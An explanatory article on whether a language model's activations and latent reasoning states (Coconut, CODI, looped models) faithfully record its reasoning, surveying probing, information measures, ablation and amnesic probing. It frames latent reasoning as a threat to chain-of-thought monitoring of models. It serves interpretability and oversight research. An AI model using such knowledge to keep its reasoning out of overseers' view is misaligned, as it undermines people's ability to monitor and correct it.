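# When an AI model's internal state counts as a faithful record of its reasoning

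## Reasoning that is not written in words

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it performs a long calculation on vectors, which are lists of numbers, and part of what people would call its reasoning can take place in that calculation. For example, a model asked to calculate 2 × (3 + 4) may answer "14" straight away, and it may have worked out that 3 + 4 is 7 without writing the 7 in its output.

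Models usually do better on hard problems if they write out their steps before answering, and this text is called the explicit chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to notes on a scratchpad. The model writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of its input for the next step. Developers can also read these notes. The notes are an incomplete account of what happens inside the model, but OpenAI has caught misbehaviour in training by monitoring them.

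Researchers have also built models that carry out several reasoning steps in vectors without writing any of them down, which is called latent reasoning. Anyone who oversees such a model has to learn about its reasoning from the vectors. Whether a vector can count as a faithful record of a reasoning step depends on what "faithful" means, and researchers' tests for faithfulness can give different results for the same vector.

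### One sum, layer by layer

A model given the prompt "2 × (3 + 4) =" splits it into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, called the token's embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The vector the model computes at a given layer and position is called an activation.

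Layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At a given position, after layer $\ell$, it is

$$x_\ell = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + \dots + (a_\ell + m_\ell),$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $a_i$ and $m_i$ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer $i$ added. The stream does no processing of its own. It works as a shared channel: a layer takes information from some directions of the vector and adds its result in others, and what it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix (the unembedding matrix) that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the scores determine the next token.

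A model could get the sum right in an obvious way. Attention brings the 3, the 4 and the plus sign together at one position, an MLP adds a vector that stands for 7, and later layers combine it with the 2. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate values like this 7. They took activations from intermediate layers and multiplied them by the unembedding matrix as if the last layer had already run, a technique known as the logit lens. LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, got 4,401 of 8,547 such sums right. In 2,799 of those 4,401 (63.6%), the unwritten intermediate value was the top-scoring token at some layer between 16 and 27, and it always reached the top just after an MLP had added its output.

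The count could be too low or too high. It could be too low because a value the lens did not find may still have been present in a form that the unembedding matrix does not pick out. It could be too high because, in a problem like 2 × (1 + 1), the intermediate value 2 also appears in the question, so a 2 at the top of the list is not evidence that the model added 1 and 1.

### Models that feed vectors back to themselves

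An ordinary model has a fixed number of layers, so when LLaMA doesn't write down the 7, it has to compute and use it in a single pass through them. Writing out the reasoning avoids this limit. Once the model has written "3 + 4 = 7", the 7 becomes part of the input, and the model can use all its layers for the next step. But writing reduces everything in the final vector to the choice of one token. A latent reasoning model instead feeds the vector back as input without turning it into a token.

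The best-known design is Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Write $e(x_t)$ for the embedding of token $t$ and $h_t$ for the final-layer vector at that position. An ordinary model uses $h_t$ to choose the next token and then takes that token's embedding as its next input. Coconut, after a marker that switches it into latent mode at position $i$, takes $h_t$ itself. Its input is then

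$$e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, h_{i+2}, \dots$$

until another marker switches it back to words and it gives its answer. Each of the vectors fed back in this way is a latent state.

Hao and colleagues train Coconut in stages, starting with ordinary examples that have written steps. At stage $k$, they replace the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ latent states, where $c$ is a number they choose. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they use two latent states per step and end with six. The training signal comes only from the text remaining after the latent states. The gradual schedule greatly improved accuracy. A model trained on the full schedule solved 34.1% of GSM8K, compared with 14.4% for one that started at the last stage and 16.5% for one that answers directly.

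CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) presented in *CODI*, does without the stages. One model learns two tasks together. As "teacher" it learns to write the steps and the answer. As "student" it produces six latent states and then the answer, with a small extra network adjusting each state before it goes back in. The quantity that training reduces is a weighted sum,

$$\alpha T + \beta S + \gamma D,$$

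where the researchers choose the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. $T$ and $S$ are ordinary prediction errors on the text that the teacher and the student have to produce. The last term, $D$, connects the two tasks. It measures, at every layer, how far the student's activation lies from the teacher's at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", and training moves the student towards the teacher. Shen and colleagues cut the final written step from the teacher's examples, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it and its activation at the colon would hold little of the reasoning.

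Neither method specifies what any particular latent state should contain. Hao and colleagues say their objective trains a latent state to help the model predict what comes next, not to compress the step it replaced. CODI compares teacher and student at one position, after all six latent states. Both kinds of model learn from written steps, but we can't infer from this training that the third latent state holds the third step.

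Recurrent-depth models, or looped transformers, run the same block of layers several times before each token. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight distinct layers, with two at the start, four in the loop and two at the end. With 32 loops it has an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of loops varies at random during training, and the model needs no special examples of reasoning. It can run more loops on a harder input, where another model would write more tokens, though each loop adds delay (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) sorts the designs by where they add computation. Written chains and Coconut add positions to the sequence, while looping adds depth at each position.

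Looping drew wide attention in September 2026, when The Information, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI had used it in its Astra model. Fortune (2026) described the worry that part of the model's reasoning would no longer be in natural language, where people can monitor it. Hashim writes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

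### Faithful and plausible

The word "faithful" comes from older work on explaining what language models do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that this work had often conflated. An interpretation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Suppose a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason for doubt.

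An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input as the supposed reasons for each output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because they would learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations, even though every explanation would be false.

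They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell how the model reasoned would not need the interpretation. They also rule out grading an interpretation against reasons that people have supplied, because that measures what the model should have done. This warning applies to the 7 in the worked sum, which is convincing because most people would add 3 and 4 first. But a model could also reach 14 through 2 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 6 + 8, which has no 7 in it, or it could have memorised the answer.

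Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any interpretation to be perfectly faithful. An interpretation is an approximation and loses information, so someone will always find an input on which it fails. They want faithfulness to be judged by degree, and the degree may differ between models, tasks and kinds of input.

### What can be false when there is no text

A written chain of thought can misdescribe the computation that produced the answer. For example, the model may print "3 + 4 = 7, 2 × 7 = 14" when it reached 14 by some other route. An activation, such as the vector after layer 20, cannot be wrong in this way because it is part of the computation rather than a description of it.

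Errors come from the people who interpret the vector and from their tools. A reader is any method that turns an activation into a claim about its content. Examples include the logit lens, probes (small classifiers trained to predict a chosen property from activations), and language models that describe activations in sentences. The resulting claim about the state can be false, and so can the further claim that the answer depended on what the reader found.

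Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gives examples from ordinary and looped models of how a probe can seem to find a result the model hasn't computed, or miss information that is present. Every input token that Merin varied left a trace in the activation at the end of the prompt, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. A probe that seems to find a computed 7 may therefore be detecting the 3 and the 4, from which the 7 follows. In another case, activations from prompts that differed only in a digit copied from the question could be told apart, so the digit was present at that position, but an ordinary probe identified it at most 52% of the time, even after 45,000 training questions.

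To test whether the answer depends on a readable state, Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts about the capital of the country where a given city lies. The model never writes the country's name. From layer 12 onwards, the country could be read at the last token of the prompt with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00. Yet when Merin replaced the whole activation there with one from a prompt about another country, the answer stayed the same. The same replacement at an earlier position did change the answer. The country could therefore be read correctly at the last token even though the answer did not come from there.

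It helps, then, to spell out any claim of faithfulness in four parts:

- the state, meaning which activation, at which layer and position, in which model;
- the reader that someone applied to it;
- the step that the reader's output is supposed to express;
- the process in which that step is supposed to have played a part.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example in which a small Coconut model works out how long someone took to solve 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. A lens-like reader, which projects each latent state onto the vocabulary, found 30, 40 and 70 as the top tokens at three successive points in the latent reasoning. At the second point, the reader returned only the number 40. Interpreting this as the step 5 × 8 = 40 relies partly on the previous position, where 5 and 8 were the second and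 third tokens on the list. However well a list of top tokens matches the textbook solution, it cannot establish that the model calculated the sudoku time and added it to the crossword time to get 70.

Researchers have tested such claims in three ways, which recent work distinguishes. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ask whether a model needs its latent states at all before they ask whether the steps are legible, and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines whether the arithmetic values that can be decoded from CODI also affect its behaviour. A state has decodable content if a stated kind of reader can recover the step from it, as when a probe finds the 7. It is causally necessary if the answer changes or fails when someone removes the state, or the part of it that carries the 7. It is counterfactually sensitive if the state and the answer change together as the step would require.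 If the question has a 5 in place of the 3, the state should carry a 9, and if someone writes a 9 into the state without changing the question, the model should answer 18.

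## Decodable content: what a probe can show

Whether a probe can read the 7 from an activation depends on the probe, the test problems, and what the probe could have predicted without the activation. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition that accounts for all three. The activation at one layer and position contains a step, relative to a class of probes, a distribution of problems and a baseline, if the best probe in the class predicts the step better across those problems from the activation and the baseline together than from the baseline alone.

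The baseline is whatever the reader may already know, such as the words of the question. The distribution matters because some sets of problems are too easy. If the second number in the bracket is always 4, for example, a probe can get the sum right from the first number alone. The definition is about prediction over many problems, so it doesn't apply to a single vector.

### Training and testing a linear probe

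Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain the value of $b + c$ in problems of the form $a \times (b + c)$. The researcher runs the model on several thousand such problems, saves the activation $h$ at the equals sign after, say, layer 20, and labels each one with the correct value of $b + c$. A linear probe converts the activation into a probability for each possible value $y$:

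$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + d).$$

Each row of the matrix $W$ produces a score for one value by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, and $d$ adds a constant to each score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts $W$ and $d$, but not the language model, to reduce the average of $-\log p(y \mid h)$ over the labelled examples.

The researcher then scores the probe on new problems. All the problems with the same pair of numbers in parentheses should be on the same side of the split between training and test sets. If the training set has 2 × (3 + 4) and the test set has 5 × (3 + 4), the probe can get the second one right by memorising that 3 and 4 go with 7.

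*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains linear probes to predict whether copying an activation from a chain of thought into a run without one will produce the right answer. Activations from the same chain resemble each other, so the study split the data by question to avoid testing a probe on a chain it had trained on. Copying worked for only 17% of the activations from LLaMA 3.1 8B. A probe that always predicted failure would have been 83% accurate, so the study reports how well the probes ranked successes above failures rather than their accuracy.

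### Why mutual information is too weak a standard

It might seem simpler to leave out the class of readers and ask how much information about the step the activation holds. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that this is what probing should estimate. The quantity is the mutual information between the step $Y$ and the activation,

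$$I(Y; h) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the step before anyone sees the activation and $H(Y \mid h)$ is what remains afterwards. A probe's average error can't fall below $H(Y \mid h)$, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

They also pointed out a problem with their own proposal. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't hold more information about any property than the text does. If every text produces different activations, the activations hold exactly as much information as the text.

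In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that standard text-generating models give different prompts different final vectors at the last token. This holds with probability one over the random starting parameters, and remains true after any finite number of training steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in existing models and found no pair whose vectors matched. Given GPT-2 Small's vectors at every position of one layer, their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error.

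This makes mutual information useless for deciding whether a model has worked out the 7. The vector at the equals sign identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines the 7, so $H(Y \mid h)$ is zero and the mutual information is at its maximum. The same is true for the 4,146 sums that LLaMA got wrong in the experiment by Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues, and even for an untrained model with random parameters. Coconut's latent states have a similar problem because the model computes them from the prompt, so they can't hold more information about a step than the prompt does.

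A trained model and a random one differ in how hard it is to extract the 7. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that it was reasonable to want to measure "ease of extraction", but said it was hard to define.

### Measuring how much work the probe does

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had asked whether a successful probe shows what is in the activations or "has the probe just learned the task?" Their test is to give the same kind of probe a second task that it can only memorise. They were studying parts of speech in ELMo, an earlier language model, and for the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept in every sentence. They defined

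$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high score on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo because it scored almost as well on the random ones.

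Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) still define decodability as selectivity in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. But Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's activations as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't cleanly separate their contributions.

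Another way to measure the work is to ask how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels and Bob has only the activations. Alice sends a first batch of $n$ labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels and batches $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the total length in bits is

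$$L = n \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{m \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_m \mid h_m)},$$

where $q_j$ is the probe trained on all the batches before $B_j$. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples makes the message short. A second version of the measure counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and gave similar results.

On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe scored only 5.6 points higher on real tags than on random ones (97.5% against 91.9%), but the random tags had a much longer description length, taking 515 kilobits to send compared with 96 for the real ones. In the layer below, before ELMo has used any context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet they still took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones.

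Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information instead. Their example is an enemy's encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are no use to anyone who can't. So they define information relative to a class $\mathcal{V}$ of readers:

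$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[h](y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h).$$

The first quantity is the lowest average error that any reader in the class $\mathcal{V}$ can reach with the activation. The second, the usable information, is how much the activation lowers that error compared with no activation ($\varnothing$). If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible reader, usable information is the same as mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is limited, computation can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does. A model can therefore make the 7 more usable at layer 20 than it was in the prompt.

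Hewitt and colleagues added the baseline $B$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h).$$

A state has decodable content when this quantity is above zero. To estimate it, a researcher trains one probe on the baseline joined to the activation and another on the baseline joined to a row of zeros, then compares their errors on test data. Comparing a probe on the activation alone with a probe on the baseline alone is easier, but it can mislead when the activation and the baseline each hold information that the other lacks. Hewitt and colleagues found that in later layers of RoBERTa, another language model, the only information about parts of speech that fades is what was already available from the word itself. With the easier comparison, all of this information had seemed to fade.

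### When the probe does the addition

For the worked sum, the probe may be adding rather than memorising, as a linear probe can add. Suppose the activation holds the 3 and the 4 but the model has never added them. If one weighted sum of the vector gives $b$ and another gives $c$, then adding the two sets of weights produces a weighted sum that gives $b + c$. The probe can assign each candidate value $y$ the score $y(b + c) - y^2/2$, which is highest when $y$ equals $b + c$. It would get every sum right, including those with pairs that were not in its training data.

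A control task wouldn't reveal this. If it gave each pair of numbers a random label, the adding probe would fail it and so look highly selective. The probe's description length would also be short, because addition is a simple rule. Giving the probe the two numbers as a baseline is too strict, because a linear probe can get the sum from them alone. The activation then adds nothing, whether or not the model computed the 7.

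This problem affects other steps less. In Merin's prompts about capitals, the unwritten step was the country where a city lies. A probe can't learn the country of a city that is missing from its training set, so if it succeeds on new cities, the link between city and country must come from the model.

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) propose a more general remedy, training a second probe on the same activations for a different target. They trained a language model on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program but never in between, so the intermediate grids are unwritten steps. A probe might recover these grids by simulating the program itself, but then it should also be able to simulate the program with different meanings for the commands, if those meanings are no harder to simulate. Jin and Rinard show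 that if the true grids are easier to decode than the grids produced under suitable alternative meanings, part of the probe's success comes from what the model learned, and their experiments supported this.

For the sum, the alternative target could be $b + 2c$. If the activation held only the 3 and the 4, a linear probe would recover 11 as easily as 7. If the probe recovered 7 clearly better than 11, that would suggest that the model had added the numbers. If it didn't, the test would be inconclusive, because the activation could hold the two numbers as well as their sum.

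The more common check is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for linear and other simple probes of what a request requires from a model, using 220 requests whose wording points to the wrong category. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations identified the right category 79.1% of the time. A classifier based on short word sequences and one based on sentence embeddings (vectors a separate model produces to represent whole sentences) both reached about 62%. So the activations gave simple probes access to information that these classifiers could not get from the wording. The comparison can't show more than that, because the text still contains all the information and a stronger text classifier might do as well as the probes.

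*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) comes closer to reasoning by using probes to identify which operation a passage of written reasoning performs. Overall, the probes beat the best text-only classifier in all three models tested. The exception was decomposition (breaking a problem into parts), where counting words worked slightly better than reading the activations. Models tend to announce decomposition in stock phrases.

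### Is a linear probe too simple?

There is a good practical case for linear probes. Hewitt and Liang found them the most selective even after tuning the alternatives, and a more powerful probe doesn't always do better on new data. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), linear probes averaged 0.964 on held-out data and one type of neural network averaged 0.897, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

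Linear content also matters in particular because attention layers and MLPs start by taking weighted sums of the vector they receive, so later layers can access whatever a linear probe can read. With a sufficiently complex mapping, however, even a randomly initialised network can appear to implement a chosen algorithm, according to work cited in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

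A model's MLPs apply nonlinear functions, so the model may use content that no linear probe can read. When Hewitt and Liang probed for grammatical structure, a network with two hidden layers identified 93.9% of the links between words, compared with 89.0% for a simpler probe. They concluded that the simpler probe couldn't access some information about syntax. Pimentel and colleagues go further and regard any limit on the probe as artificial, since a weak probe may lead researchers to miss what the model has learned.

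Both sides are right, but about different errors. Keeping the probe simple reduces false positives from memorising, though not from the probe doing the addition itself, and it makes false negatives more likely. A linear probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that a step is absent. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe class as a hypothesis about how the model stores the content, and take no side on which class is correct. On that view, the claim "layer 20 contains the 7" is incomplete unless it specifies which probes can find the 7.

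### From "decodable" to "recorded"

People who take a successful probe as evidence that an activation records a reasoning step are relying on an argument like this:

1. The probe predicts the step from the activation on new problems.
2. The activation therefore carries information about the step that this kind of probe can use.
3. It carries that information because the model worked out the step.
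4. The model used the result to reach its answer.

A well-designed test establishes the first claim, and the second follows from it. The third needs more than high accuracy, since the probe itself may have computed the step or detected something that only correlates with it. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that is "computable from" an activation and one that is "encoded in" it. Good baselines and alternative targets can make the third claim more likely.

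The argument fails at the fourth claim. The researcher trains the probe on saved activations, so the probe's accuracy would be the same even if every later layer ignored the step. In Merin's experiment, the first claim is true and the fourth is false, because the country was readable at the last token but replacing the activation there left the answer unchanged. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to find candidates, not to show what a model uses. Checking a candidate requires an intervention on the model, such as amnesic probing, which deletes the information the probe reads and tests whether the model's behaviour changes.

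## Causal necessity: what removing a state can show

To test whether the 7 in the worked sum is causally necessary, a researcher could delete it from the activation at the equals sign, run the remaining layers, and see whether the model still answers "14".

Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the share of its performance that the model loses. Let $M(x)$ be a score for the model's answer to problem $x$, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $S$ be the part of the computation under test and $r$ the value that replaces it. Then, averaging over many problems,

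$$N(S) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[M(x;\, S \leftarrow r)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[M(x)\right]}.$$

A value of 0 means that the model does as well as before, and 1 means that it loses everything.

$S$ can be a whole activation, a single direction within one, or a set of activations, such as all six latent states in a CODI model, and the choice can change the result. The whole activation at the equals sign also carries the 2, so the model may need that activation without needing the direction that a probe for the 7 uses. A set can be necessary even if no single member is, because the remaining members may be able to replace the one removed.

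### Choosing a replacement

Removing part of a computation is called ablation, but later layers still need a vector to work on, so the researcher has to put something in its place. There are four common choices, and each asks a different question about the sum:

- Zeros test whether the model can manage with no signal at all at that point.
- The mean activation over many sums keeps whatever those sums have in common, so it tests whether the model needs what is specific to this one.
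- Random noise added to the activation tests how much corruption the answer can survive.
- Resampling uses the activation from another problem picked at random. It tests whether the model needs the state from this problem or just a normal-looking state.

The result of resampling depends on which problem the researcher picks to supply the replacement state. If the original problem has an intermediate sum of 7 and the replacement comes from 5 × (1 + 6), the replacement also contains a 7. Researchers therefore average over several replacements.

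Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) show in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these choices can also differ in strength. They studied neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true, and paired each true statement with a false one. If a neuron's value is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, any replacement value $v$ has a "dose"

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

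At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its original value, at 0 it no longer favours either verdict, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron's value is 10 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of $\lambda = -1.5$, which pushes the model towards "false" harder than the neuron's value on the false statement would. The dose also varies from prompt to prompt, which makes the results of zero or mean ablation hard to compare across prompts.

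### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, combined ablation with probes to test whether a model uses what a probe can read. They worked with BERT, an earlier language model, and asked whether it needs grammatical information to predict words. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
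2. Remove the direction that the probe uses. For a single direction $w$, the new activation is $\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$. A property with many possible values needs one direction for each.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a probe does barely better than always guessing the most common value.
4. Feed the result to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.
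5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations and compare the damage.
6. Give the model the correct values of the property, retrain the layers that follow, and see whether performance recovers.

Removing grammatical relations (such as subject and object) cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%. Removing the markers for where a phrase begins didn't lower BERT's accuracy, although a probe could read them with 85.1% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it lowered BERT's accuracy.

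The first of these results has not held up well. For grammatical relations, step 3 had removed 738 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers, and removing 738 random directions instead lowered accuracy to 12.3%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and also tried two newer methods that remove only one direction per value. Mean projection computes these directions from the average activation for each value, and LEACE provably prevents any linear probe from reading the property afterwards. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the accuracy after removing random directions in brackets.

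| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine-grained part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes, 2020 | 7.1% (12.3%) | 12.3% (56.5%) | 61.9% (89.7%) |
| Repeated probes, 2025 | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In the 2025 run of the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties. With the newer methods, removing the chosen directions always did more damage, but the losses were much smaller. BERT seems to use all three properties, though far less than the 2020 figures suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries.

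Even a careful method may remove too little or too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used separate probes to check how thoroughly an intervention changed its target and how much it disturbed another property. They compared two removal methods, including the one from 2020, with four that write a different value into the activation. These four were more reliable than the removal methods in every layer of BERT, but no method was reliable in every layer. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, warn that it is often impossible to be sure an edit to an activation affected only the intended property.

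### When the answer survives

Elazar and colleagues argued that if removing a property has little or no effect, the property is not a significant part of how the model does the task. Barez and colleagues reject this inference because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer by another route.

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. On a simple counterfactual view, one event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a standard counterexample to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the simple view implies that neither rock caused it to break. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, yet the bottle would still have broken without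 hers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) applies the same lesson to ablation, arguing that a part may have played a role even if removing it doesn't make the model's behaviour worse.

A single activation can hold more than one copy of the same information. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) imagine a vector that stores the structure of a sentence twice. If the model uses one copy and a probe learns the other, editing the probe's copy doesn't change the model's output. They found signs of such redundancy in BERT when they estimated how much information each half of an activation held about a word's place in the sentence structure. One half held an estimated 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the other 2.6, and both together only 2.7.

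Researchers developed the dropout probe, which has random parts of the activation hidden from it during training, so it has to learn every copy of the information it is trained to detect. They then used probes to edit BERT's activations to fit a different reading of an ambiguous sentence. Edits made with one type of ordinary probe had little or no effect on BERT's predictions, but edits made with the dropout version had a much larger effect. Using dropout probes, they also found that a question-answering version of BERT used sentence structure, which earlier work had found no evidence of.

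Other parts of the model can also compensate when one part is removed, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time while a 7-billion-parameter model recalled facts. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. When the replaced output came from a layer in the middle of the model, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss in that score.

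Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on ordinary text by replacing individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score but replacing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Some of it came from the rescaling that models apply to the final vector before scoring tokens. Removing a head's output tends to shorten that vector, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. They roughly estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution.

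Ahmad and colleagues argue that "repair" is the wrong word. They examined 81 neurons and other directions, downstream of the neurons carrying the model's verdict, that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Even in the undamaged model, 52 of these counteracted the verdict in proportion to its strength. Suppose a state adds 1 to an answer's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the state also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though nothing has switched on to repair the damage. The 0.3 correctly measures the state's net effect but greatly understates its contribution of 1.

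This explanation is incomplete if some components are dormant until others fail. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". After the three heads that copy the name were ablated, two heads that normally suppress names explained 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads worked by a different mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit fitted their account, so the disagreement is partly about the remaining heads.

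### When removal damages something else

Removing a state can also make it look necessary when it carries no reasoning step. A model is trained only on activations it produces itself, and an ablation can create combinations that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda found cases in which setting a helpful head's output to zero raised the right token's score, purely because of the rescaling. Replacing a state with its mean can cause the same problem. In Mueller's example, the values of two neurons always lie on a circle, and their mean is the centre, a combination the neurons never produce.

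Suppose the third latent state in a model holds no reasoning step, but later layers rely on a vector of roughly normal size being there. Replacing the state with zeros could ruin the answer. If substituting a state from another problem works just as well as the original, the answer depended on having some state in that position, but not on the original's content.

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) used replacement values that the model produces naturally. The researchers set a neuron to the value it would have had if the subject were "authors" instead of "author", and measured how far the model's preference shifted from singular to plural verbs. This keeps the neuron within its normal range, though its new value may still not fit the rest of the sentence. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zeros as replacement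 values, or holding the rescaling fixed during ablation.

Random-direction controls address the same worry, because damage caused merely by disturbing the vector should also appear when the directions are random. But activations vary much more along some directions than others, so removing a random direction may disturb them too little for a fair comparison. It helps to match the control to the original intervention in the damage it does as well as in its size.

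### Removing several states together

Joint ablation is the obvious remedy for overdetermination. If removing either state alone leaves the answer unchanged but removing both makes it wrong, the pair is necessary. But there can be too many combinations to test easily. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples.

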